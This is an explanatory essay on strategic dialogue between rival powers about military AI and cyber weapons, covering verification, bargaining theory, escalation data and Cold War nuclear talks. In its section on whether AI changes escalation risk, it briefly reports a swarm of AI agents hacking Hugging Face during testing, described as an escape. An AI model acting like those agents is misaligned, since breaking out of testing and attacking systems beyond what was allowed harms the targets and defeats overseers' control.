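# Strategic dialogue between rival powers on AI and cyber weapons: shared vocabulary and redlines

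## What rival powers need to tell each other about AI and cyber weapons

Strategic dialogue means regular talks between rival states about how each thinks about, plans for and would limit the use of force. The United States and the Soviet Union held such talks about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since then, cyber weapons and military AI have also become important. Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems, and a cyber weapon is software made to disrupt or damage them. Military AI is AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence, cyber operations or command decisions. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher made an early and prominent case for talks about both in *The Age of AI* (2021). They proposed that the leaders of rival states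 speak with one another regularly about the forms of war they do not want.

Besides contact between leaders, the three authors wanted the main cyber and AI powers to compare their doctrines, meaning their settled ideas about when and how they would use their forces. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on the book for the magazine Noema, Gardels explains that this comparison should help each power understand the others' motives, intentions and redlines. A redline is an act that a state says or shows it will answer with serious consequences. A government can announce a redline in a speech, or establish one by answering the same kind of act in the same way until its rival recognizes the pattern.

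The proposal also included steps beyond talks. Nuclear states would review their safeguards against cyberattacks on early-warning systems and on nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors and communications a state uses to warn of, order and restrain the use of nuclear weapons. Rivals would agree on ways to give leaders as much time as possible to decide in a crisis, so that no machine takes an irrevocable step before a person has thought about it. The major AI powers would also use diplomacy and the threat of force to try to keep the most destructive technology from spreading. That last step would require far more cooperation than talks do, because two rivals would have to act together against third parties.

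The authors did not think the United States should stop building such weapons. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they predicted that an American halt would produce "a less balanced world", with less regard for democratic accountability in how states develop and use the weapons. They expected the competition to continue and wanted each side to know, in general terms, what the other was doing. They also wanted the talks to begin in peacetime. Schmidt explained why at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021). Kissinger's generation worked out its nuclear doctrines after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet test, and Schmidt hoped that this time the conversation would come before a disaster.

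Two years later, Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison narrowed the proposal to the United States and China, which they regarded as the two AI superpowers. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) suggested that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping hold a private conversation around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would describe how he personally assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts would then prepare the next round of talks. In the longer run, Kissinger and Allison wanted an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They dismissed calls to pause or abolish advanced AI because, they argued, no great power that feared a rival's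 use of a new technology had ever given up developing it.

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. A conversation between Biden and Xi would have been Track 1. Kissinger and Allison compared their advisory group to Track 2 because its members would be chosen for their judgment and fairness and would serve without formal endorsement from their governments.

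Washington wanted Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from spreading. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's journal, The Strategist, argued that this was unlikely to work because American export controls, in force since October 2022, were aimed at China itself. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips in the same week that Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two presidents still agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rivals can evidently discuss how they would use a technology while they fight over its supply. The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the harder question of whether they could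 also police its spread together, which the article doubted.

### Why cyber and AI weapons are hard to count

Missile silos are large and stay in one place, so analysts can count them from satellite photographs. Kissinger and Allison point out that making nuclear weapons also required complex infrastructure, starting with uranium enrichment, and that the products were physical and therefore countable. Washington and Moscow informally agreed that neither would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory. Each could estimate the other's forces without relying on its word. Gardels credits this reliable count, together with constant contact between leaders, with a rough balance of power that deterred both deliberate war and war by mistake.

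Cyber weapons are software, so satellites cannot photograph them, and their owners can easily copy them and store them on ordinary computers. Military AI is also software, but some of what it runs on is easier to see. Data centres are big buildings, and China needs American licences to buy chips such as Nvidia's H200. An outsider who counts a rival's chips can roughly estimate its computing power, but cannot tell whether the rival is using them to translate documents or choose targets.

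AI and cyber weapons are hard to restrict partly because the technology also has civilian uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI, which has countless civilian uses, with landmines and missiles, which have few uses outside war. It concludes that an absolute ban on military applications of AI is probably infeasible. Much cyber software also has civilian uses. A company's security staff and an intruder may use the same program to probe the company's network for weak points.

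Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation or caused an incident. It is usually clear where a ballistic missile came from, but an attacker in a network can work through other people's machines in several countries and deny everything afterwards. A victim may not even know when a cyber conflict began, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. A surprise attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor would be an unmistakable start, but it might be unclear whether industrial sabotage, the theft of state secrets or a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline counts as one.

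Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side considers important. A state can therefore escalate without knowing it. Suppose it breaks into a rival's military communications to read messages, and regards this as ordinary spying. If the same network also carries orders to nuclear forces, the rival may see the intrusion as the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Neither government could have foreseen this by counting weapons.

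Secrecy hampers talks about cyber weapons more than any of their other properties. Many of these weapons exploit a software flaw that the target has not noticed. If the owner demonstrates the weapon or describes it too exactly, the defender can repair the flaw and the weapon stops working. A missile, by contrast, is just as dangerous after its silo has been photographed. States therefore have good reason to hide their cyber capabilities. According to the Hoover Institution essay, this concealment is destabilising in itself, because governments that misjudge each other's power are more likely to miscalculate. Kissinger had raised the problem earlier, in *World Order* (2014). According to Segal's *Kissinger on Cyberspace*, he wrote there that rules for cyberspace require a common understanding of capabilities, and that the main powers are reluctant to demonstrate theirs. At the Council on Foreign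 Relations lecture, he raised a related worry that a government warning a rival about a danger from AI may teach the rival something it had not yet developed.

According to Kissinger and colleagues, AI adds a further uncertainty, because even a state that uses an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful it is or what it will do in a given situation. A government can promise restraint only for weapons whose behaviour it can predict. Kissinger and colleagues also doubted that an AI weapon would respond to the signals and feints that human commanders have used to probe each other. A commander who moves a fleet slowly to give the enemy time to think, for example, relies on a person on the other side noticing.

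Some specialists think the danger is smaller than Kissinger believed. Segal, who directs the cyberspace programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in response to *World Order* that cyberattacks are mainly an economic threat, not an existential one. He cited Thomas Rid and Jon Lindsay among the scholars who see the impact of cyberattacks as limited. The Hoover Institution essay is concerned about AI, but it opens with military historians who found that new technology changes the outcome of wars less than people expect. These are serious reasons to doubt warnings of a single crippling attack, but they count less against dialogue, because the case for it requires only that two nuclear powers could misread a limited operation.

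### How AI changes cyber operations

A network attack often begins with a flaw in a program's code. The attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit (software that uses the flaw to gain control) and then move from the first computer to the one that matters. This used to take scarce specialists a long time. AI models can now do much of the work. They search large amounts of code for flaws, write exploits and adapt to what they find inside a network. In November 2026, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. He was arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead, so his remark is better evidence of how Washington sees the danger than of how large it is.

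According to the Hoover Institution essay, low cost and deniability are likely to increase the number of states and groups with cyber weapons. Each newcomer makes attribution harder by adding a suspect to what was once a short list of governments. As the list grows, a third party has a better chance of setting two rivals against each other, and an innocent rival has more need of a credible way to deny involvement.

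AI also makes each side's knowledge go out of date faster. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code, so a flaw that an attacker has kept in reserve for years may disappear overnight. An attacker who expects this has a motive to use the flaw early, which is dangerous in a crisis. Intelligence estimates of a rival's cyber forces become outdated too, because the rival can lose exploits overnight and replace them just as quickly.

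Schmidt worried most about speed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that humans may not have time to make the decision in an active cyberwar, and he wanted diplomats to discuss systems that might start a war because of a computer's mistake. A state can require human approval for every response, but approval takes time, and a state that believes its enemy has dropped this requirement will feel pressure to do the same. AI can also produce false evidence while leaders are deciding. The Hoover Institution essay describes a scenario in which leaders must judge an apparent attack while convincing videos of statements nobody made are circulating.

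### Dialogue and arms control

Arms control agreements limit what the parties may own, deploy or test, and usually include some way to check compliance. In strategic dialogue, rival governments tell each other what they intend and how they would interpret certain actions, without limiting any weapons. The military network described earlier, which also carries nuclear orders, illustrates the difference. An arms control agreement might cap the number of units that attack such networks, though neither side could verify the cap. In a dialogue, one government could tell the other that it would treat any intrusion there, even for spying, as preparation for a nuclear strike. It could do so without revealing an exploit or giving up a unit. The other government might doubt that the warning was sincere, but it could no longer claim that the network was an ordinary target.

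Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, stop short of arms limits but make a rival's conduct easier to read. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, while arms control relies on agreed limits and reductions. The paper says it may be too early for AI arms control, for reasons it takes from Kissinger and Allison: private companies lead AI development, AI has no large physical facilities to inspect, and it advances faster than negotiators work.

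Kissinger did not strictly separate dialogue from arms control. *The Age of AI* refers to competition within "verifiable limits", and his essay with Allison has arms control in its title but recommends a conversation as the first step. He seems to have thought of dialogue as the beginning of a longer process. In a 2023 interview quoted by the Morning Star, he called for "baby steps towards arms control", in which each side would show the other material about its capabilities. That is a lot to ask of states whose cyber weapons lose their value once revealed. Even without a method of verification, two governments can still tell each other which acts they would regard as an attack.

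### The position in December 2026

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two countries have agreed on a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents and on a dialogue about AI, in which they plan to share methods of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Bessent's account of their November understanding does not specify what counts as a "major" military action or how much a human must do to be "involved". Governments that want to settle such questions must first decide whether the benefits of talking to an adversary outweigh the drawbacks, and the Soviet-American record is their main precedent. They then have to choose a channel and participants, compare their terms, explain their doctrines, set redlines for cyber operations and for military AI, prepare for incidents,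 and check that the other side has understood.

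## Whether talking to an adversary is worth it

If a government wants a rival's territory and expects to take it easily, talks about doctrine will not change its mind. Dialogue has a better chance of preventing war when neither side wants to fight but either might misjudge the other. The case for it therefore depends on how misjudgments lead to war and whether an enemy's words can correct them.

### How misreading leads to war

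Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain. The British often overlooked that Germany's trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

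The security dilemma is more dangerous when a state is less able to absorb losses. According to Jervis, a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, but one that might not survive has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign.

A similar suspicion now surrounds AI models that find flaws in software, because both defenders and attackers can use them. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Their capabilities alone alarmed him; according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

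In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled two governments that would both prefer not to build new weapons. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is an aggressor who will arm whatever happens. The most nervous kind of government arms because of that chance. A slightly calmer government must then allow for nervous rivals as well as aggressive ones, so it arms too, and the same reasoning extends to ever calmer governments until everyone arms. Baliga and Sjöström proved that under certain conditions an arms race is the only possible outcome, even when aggressors are extremely rare.

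Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the security dilemma could not explain war by itself. If a state arms for defence and its frightened rival prepares to attack, the two could still negotiate, and both have a reason to do so to avoid the losses of war. Suppose they are disputing something worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both believe they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain $30 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, each expects to gain $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

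Fearon asked why the two states do not compare their information and correct their estimates. He answered that leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight, and reasons to misstate it. A leader may exaggerate to win a better deal, or hide a capability because revealing it would make it easier to counter.

Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it intended to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The two governments were in contact throughout, so a lack of communication was not the problem.

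Fearon also described a commitment problem, which better information cannot solve. Two states may agree about their relative strength and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain later. For example, a declining power may attack a rising one because the rising power cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. Talks about terms and redlines would do little to solve that problem, since the weaker state would fear what the stronger one could do later, whatever the stronger one intends now.

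*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he identifies for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that which disputes end in fighting is a matter of chance. If so, dialogue may make war less likely, but nobody will be able to point to a particular war it prevented.

### Why anyone would believe a rival

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such messages carry information, using the example of an employer assigning a new worker to a demanding job or an easy one. If the worker would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her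 claim. When interests partly coincide, a message can still be informative, but it will be vaguer.

Rivals in a crisis often resemble a worker who always claims high ability, whether it is true or not. Fearon considered a state that announces which interests it would fight for before its rival decides how much to demand. If a tough announcement led the rival to demand less, even states with weak resolve would make one. The rival would then learn nothing from the announcement and make the same demand it would have made without it. To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leader's reputation, but those actions can themselves bring war closer.

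Later work gave words a larger role. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, pointed out that a threatened state may arm, look for allies or strike first, so even a private threat is risky for the state that makes it. A state that threatens anyway reveals something about how much it cares. For the same reason, a determined state may attack without warning if it expects that a warning would only give its enemy time to prepare.

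Reputation can also make words credible. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager, 2016), a review of this research, describes a model by the political scientist Anne Sartori in which a state caught bluffing finds it harder to be believed afterwards. States therefore have a reason to be honest about most disputes. However, a state with a good reputation will also fight over more issues to keep it, and in many of the cases the model covers, this makes war more likely overall. Trager also reports historical evidence that officials listen to adversaries and allies. In British documents from between the Crimean War and the First World War, about half of the inferences that foreign-policy officials drew came from diplomatic encounters.

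Baliga and Sjöström offer the most encouraging result for dialogue. In their model, letting two governments exchange messages before deciding whether to arm cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that committed aggressors are rare enough. The messages work because governments that care most about keeping the rival from arming send different messages from those that care most about knowing what the rival will do.

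Baliga and Sjöström set two limits on this result. Cheap talk cannot help if the danger comes from a faulty warning system, because a sincere promise of peace does not stop a false alarm. It is also useless if striking first brings a large advantage, because each side will then want to attack even if it believes the other is peaceful. Cyber weapons come close to both limits, because they can cause alarms that are hard to interpret, and they can reward striking first since they may not stay usable for long.

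### A worked example

Suppose that State A finds that a rival's software has broken into its missile-warning network. A estimates a 0.6 chance that this is the start of an attack and a 0.4 chance that it is an accident. It can hold back or retaliate, and the numbers below show how much it would lose with each choice.

| | The intrusion was an accident | The intrusion was an attack |
|---|---|---|
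| A holds back | 0 | 150 |
| A retaliates | 100 | 50 |

If the chance that A was attacked is p, A's expected loss is 150p if it holds back and 100(1 − p) + 50p, or 100 − 50p, if it retaliates. The two are equal when p is 0.5, so A should retaliate above that figure and hold back below it. At 0.6, A's expected loss is 90 if it holds back and 70 if it retaliates, so it retaliates despite a 40 per cent chance that nobody attacked it.

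The rival now tells A, "This was a malfunction." An innocent rival and an attacker both want A to hold back. If both always send this message, it is as uninformative as the worker's claim of high ability, so A still puts the chance of an attack at 0.6 and retaliates.

Now suppose A accepts the message only with supporting evidence. An innocent rival can always supply it, and an attacker can produce a convincing forgery half the time. Out of 100 such crises, A would receive a convincing message in all 40 accidents and in 30 of the 60 attacks. The chance of an attack, given a convincing message, is therefore 30 out of 70, or about 0.43. This is below 0.5, so A holds back.

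More generally, let s be the share of attackers who can send a convincing message. The chance of an attack after A receives one is 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4). This is below 0.5 only if 0.6s is less than 0.4, so s must be less than two thirds.

| Share of attackers who can send a convincing message | Chance of an attack after the message | A's best response to the message | A's average cost over all cases |
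|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | Retaliate | 70 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 | Either | 70 |
| Half | 0.43 | Hold back | 60 |
| A quarter | 0.27 | Hold back | 45 |
| None | 0 | Hold back | 30 |

The message can be worth having even if it is unreliable. When half of attackers can fake it, A no longer retaliates against an innocent rival and is better off on average, although it fails to answer 30 attacks in every 100 crises. A government would need stronger evidence if it put the harm of an unanswered attack well above 150, or if it began with more suspicion. If A's initial estimate were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the message would work only if fewer than a quarter of attackers could fake it.

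Technical data make innocence harder to fake. An innocent rival could hand over the faulty program and a record of the commands it received and when it ran, and A's engineers could compare these with the traces in their own network. An attacker could forge such records, but would have to do it quickly and without knowing everything A had found. Sharing the data would also be risky for an innocent rival, because they might reveal how its software works.

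The rival's past conduct also helps A judge its explanation. If the rival has admitted earlier malfunctions and its explanations have proved correct, a lie now would make it less likely to be believed later. But it might still lie. In Sartori's model, states bluff over issues that are worth the risk of getting caught but not worth a war. The model does not cover a government that has already begun a nuclear attack, but such a government would hardly worry about its reputation. For an intrusion in a warning network, A should therefore give more weight to the data than to the rival's record.

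The example also assumes that an innocent rival always answers, so A treats silence as proof of guilt. That would be dangerous in practice. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### The case against talking

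A common objection is that a hostile government uses talks to buy time. The Anglo-German naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British, is a strong example. Hitler signed it without intending to respect it. As Baliga and Sjöström recount, Joseph Goebbels boasted in 1940 that Germany's enemies had left it alone while it was weak and had gone to war only once it was well armed. Strategic dialogue offers less to a government with such plans, because the other side limits no weapons and can keep preparing while it talks. The danger is that officials become reluctant to arm or impose sanctions for fear of harming the talks.

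The related complaint that rivals demand concessions in return for talking has some support in the US-Chinese record. When the two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation tried to reverse American limits on technology exports, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). More recently, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. An American sceptic could reasonably regard this as a request for a concession in advance. The US has not had to concede much so far, however, since the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite Washington's move to tighten chip controls.

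Some American specialists put more emphasis on deterrence. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking and should penalize Chinese operations. Deterrence is compatible with dialogue, because it works only if the other side knows which acts will bring a response.

David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, accepts that the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says the dialogue has lasted seven years because it serves both sides' interest in avoiding an unintended conflict. But talks can be a waste of time even when both sides have good reason to hold them. In the same podcast, his colleague Ryan Hass calls the Biden administration's official AI talks with China "shambolic",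 because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

Another objection is that openness helps the stronger side. A weaker state may depend on its rival's ignorance of where its forces are and how well they work. If it described its command networks in detail, it might give its rival a list of targets. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, considers nuclear and other strategic capabilities too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. He would rather build on agreed principles than rush into substantive military talks. This is a good argument against exchanging details of capabilities, but a less convincing one against telling a rival which acts would count as an attack. A weaker state may gain more from giving that warning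 because it is less able to absorb a mistake.

Some Chinese analysts also fear that safeguards such as hotlines would encourage the United States to take risks. They argue that if Washington can rely on a hotline to contain an accident, it can send its ships and hackers closer to Chinese targets. In *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, a Chinese cybersecurity expert voices a related suspicion, that Britain's true aim in warning about AI is to keep its own ability to attack with AI while denying other countries a deterrent. The concern about risk-taking is plausible, since people often behave less carefully when they feel protected. But a hotline protects Chinese operations as much as American ones, and a dialogue that includes redlines can make probing more dangerous, because a country that crosses one can no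 longer claim ignorance. Chinese opinion is also divided. Sun told Lim and Kok that a US-Chinese alert system for AI incidents would not require prior trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

A more fundamental objection is that rivals can learn each other's limits without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining. Each side watches what the other does and refrains from doing, and both settle on boundaries that are easy to recognise. In the Second World War, for example, Britain and Germany both had poison gas, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other. The strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett apply a similar idea to cyberspace. They describe an "agreed competition" in which states constantly operate against each other below the level of armed attack and learn from experience how far they can go. US Cyber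 Command adopted a similar view in 2018. It claimed, in a passage quoted in a paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, that American operations would "clarify the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in cyberspace".

Tacit bargaining works well for acts that both sides can see. Everybody knows whether an army has used gas, but an intrusion may stay hidden for years, and its victim may then blame the wrong state. A rival may also misread an operation's purpose. The Cato paper warns that a pre-emptive operation meant to be defensive may look like aggression to the target. States have had many chances to learn from such mistakes in routine spying, but they have far less experience of intrusions into nuclear command networks and cannot safely get more by trial and error.

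### How often cyber operations have escalated

Misreading cyber operations would matter less if they almost never led to anything worse. The Cato paper examined 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing a website or briefly knocking it offline. States that responded usually matched the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it.

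Some states seem to have used cyber operations as a substitute for force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of traffic disabled the websites of Turkish banks and government offices. The Cato paper describes this as much safer than a Russian missile strike on a Turkish base. However, only 11 of the 272 cyber operations appear to have produced even a temporary political concession.

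A later version of the same dataset runs to 2020. It contains 433 incidents according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, but 429 according to the published article, *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023). Espionage accounts for 61 per cent of incidents and attempts to damage or destroy systems for less than 11 per cent. No incident scored above 6 on a severity scale of 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death.

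These figures have important gaps. The researchers could count only operations that somebody made public and attributed to a state, and the Cato paper acknowledges that there were surely countless others. A count of cyber responses would also miss cases where states respond by other means. When Iran attacked Albanian computer systems, for example, Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause.

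The answer also depends on what researchers mean by escalation. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) classified 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 by their operational impact, links to a state, connection to a crisis and whether they were sustained. They found that 33 were escalatory, 15 were not and 6 did not qualify for assessment. Two researchers coding the cases separately agreed on nearly all of the escalation labels. The share of escalatory campaigns is much higher than in the Cato paper, but the two findings are compatible because a campaign can meet Arfaoui and colleagues' criteria without provoking a harsher reply. Their definition is designed to capture escalation well below armed conflict.

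Survey experiments help explain why states might respond mildly to cyberattacks. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an enemy attacked by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks, even when they thought the harm was comparable. A survey of voters doesn't reproduce the decisions a president faces in a crisis, and wargames with officials come somewhat closer. But the result suggests leaders may have political room to hold back after a cyberattack.

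The historical record is therefore reassuring about spying and disruption. But it provides very little evidence about intrusions into nuclear command and control during a crisis, which are rare and would be far more dangerous. An average over hundreds of minor incidents cannot show how State A would behave in the worked example.

### Whether AI changes the answer

Past restraint may have depended on limits that AI is removing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyber weapons have almost always had only tactical uses. Attackers struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for a sophisticated, large-scale attack. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly attributes the absence of the long-predicted cyber catastrophe to operational and organisational constraints. It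 argues that automation could overcome these constraints, or at least enlarge low-level campaigns until they become a substitute for war.

Another reason serious escalation has been rare is that human operators calibrated their operations carefully, according to an article on the website Just Security. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may not behave as their owners intend. Lim and Kok report that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Xiao describes the incident as an escape during testing. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

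Agents could also make the message less informative. The worked example assumed that an innocent rival can always explain what happened, but a government may not know what its own agents have done. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one case in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, and concludes that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace under such conditions. Suppose that half of attackers can still send a convincing message, but only 70 per cent of innocent rivals can establish the facts in time. Out of 100 crises, A would then receive 30 messages from attackers and 28 from innocent rivals. The chance that a message came from an attacker would be about 0.52, so A would retaliate. This would happen even though attackers had become no better at lying, because fewer innocent rivals could show what had happened.

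CNAS (2025) warns that attacks conducted entirely by machines could undermine people's ability to de-escalate. Such attacks may move so fast that even a truthful explanation would arrive too late to prevent a response.

AI might also give a government more time to ask questions, by detecting intrusions faster. Hugging Face detected the intruders almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The same tools could help an innocent rival find the fault in its software. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) expects such agents to intensify competition between states by making attacks cheaper, but also expects states to keep trying to avoid undue escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI is somewhat likely to raise the chance that smaller conflicts draw the great powers into war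 with each other. It leaves open whether better early warning and crisis management could offset the danger.

Data from before 2020 cannot settle whether talking to an adversary is worth it, because the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation was in 2025. For now, the strongest reason to talk is that governments will need to explain accidents faster than before, and will find it hard to agree on what counts as proof after one has happened.

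## How Washington and Moscow learned each other's nuclear concepts

By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities, but their officials reasoned differently about nuclear weapons. Over the next 25 years, scientists, ministers, negotiators and finally military chiefs from both countries explained their reasoning to one another. Historians still disagree about how much each side learned.

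### The concepts at issue

American strategists built their theory around second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If both sides have this ability, neither gains by attacking first. A state has a first-strike incentive when it could destroy so much of its rival's arsenal that attacking would leave it less damaged than waiting. Parity means rough equality between two arsenals, though rivals may disagree about what to count.

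The incentive to strike first depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and each missile carries one warhead with a 70 per cent chance of destroying an enemy silo. A side that fires all its missiles destroys 700 of the enemy's, which leaves the enemy with 300 and itself with none. If every missile carries three warheads instead, the attacker can aim two at each silo. The chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so about 90 enemy missiles survive. The attacker has fired only 667 missiles and has 333 left.

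Missile defence further increases the incentive to strike first. The 90 surviving missiles carry 270 warheads, and a defence that can stop 250 of them lets only 20 through. Against a full attack by 3,000 warheads, the same defence would let 2,750 through. It therefore mainly helps the side that strikes first, even if its builders only wanted to protect their cities. A rival that sees it being built has to add missiles to be sure it can retaliate.

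Soviet leaders did not begin with this theory. They were building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow and saw nothing threatening in a weapon that shot down other weapons. Their strategists also doubted that any nuclear balance could last. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a thesis based on interviews with retired Soviet officials, found that the strategists expected new technology to keep upsetting the balance. They believed stability required one side to be clearly superior, and they wanted to be that side. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* traced a similar outlook to Marxism, which treats history as a struggle with no lasting stability until socialism wins.

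### The scientists' meetings

Soviet scientists heard the American case against missile defence before Soviet ministers did. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear dangers. At the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper arguing that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Most Soviet participants were unconvinced.

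Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, also organised a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament, where many of the same people could return to an argument over several years. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, took part. In 1967, Doty described mutual deterrence as an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked (quoted in National Security Archive, 2021).

Some of these scientists also had access to the White House. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser who had attended Pugwash, told President Lyndon Johnson in January 1967 that he had spent much of his career on defensive systems and now believed the offence would always overcome them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy a missile defence, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised against it because he thought Moscow would have to enlarge its offensive force in response.

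### McNamara and Kosygin at Glassboro

Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had argued to Soviet leaders that missile defences should be limited.

Over lunch on the first day, McNamara argued for limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin thought offensive weapons were the real cause of tension and wanted to consider "the entire complex of the arms race", according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. McNamara had also shocked him by saying in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. To McNamara, the comparison showed that a rival could always overwhelm a defence for less than it cost to build, but Kosygin saw it as a "commercial approach" to the problem.

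McNamara and Johnson told Kosygin that they wanted to limit offensive weapons too. Two days later, he still described the American proposal as covering only defensive systems, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and Johnson had to correct him again. Kosygin may have ignored this for tactical reasons. He also told Johnson that talks on cutting military budgets could only be academic while the Vietnam War continued.

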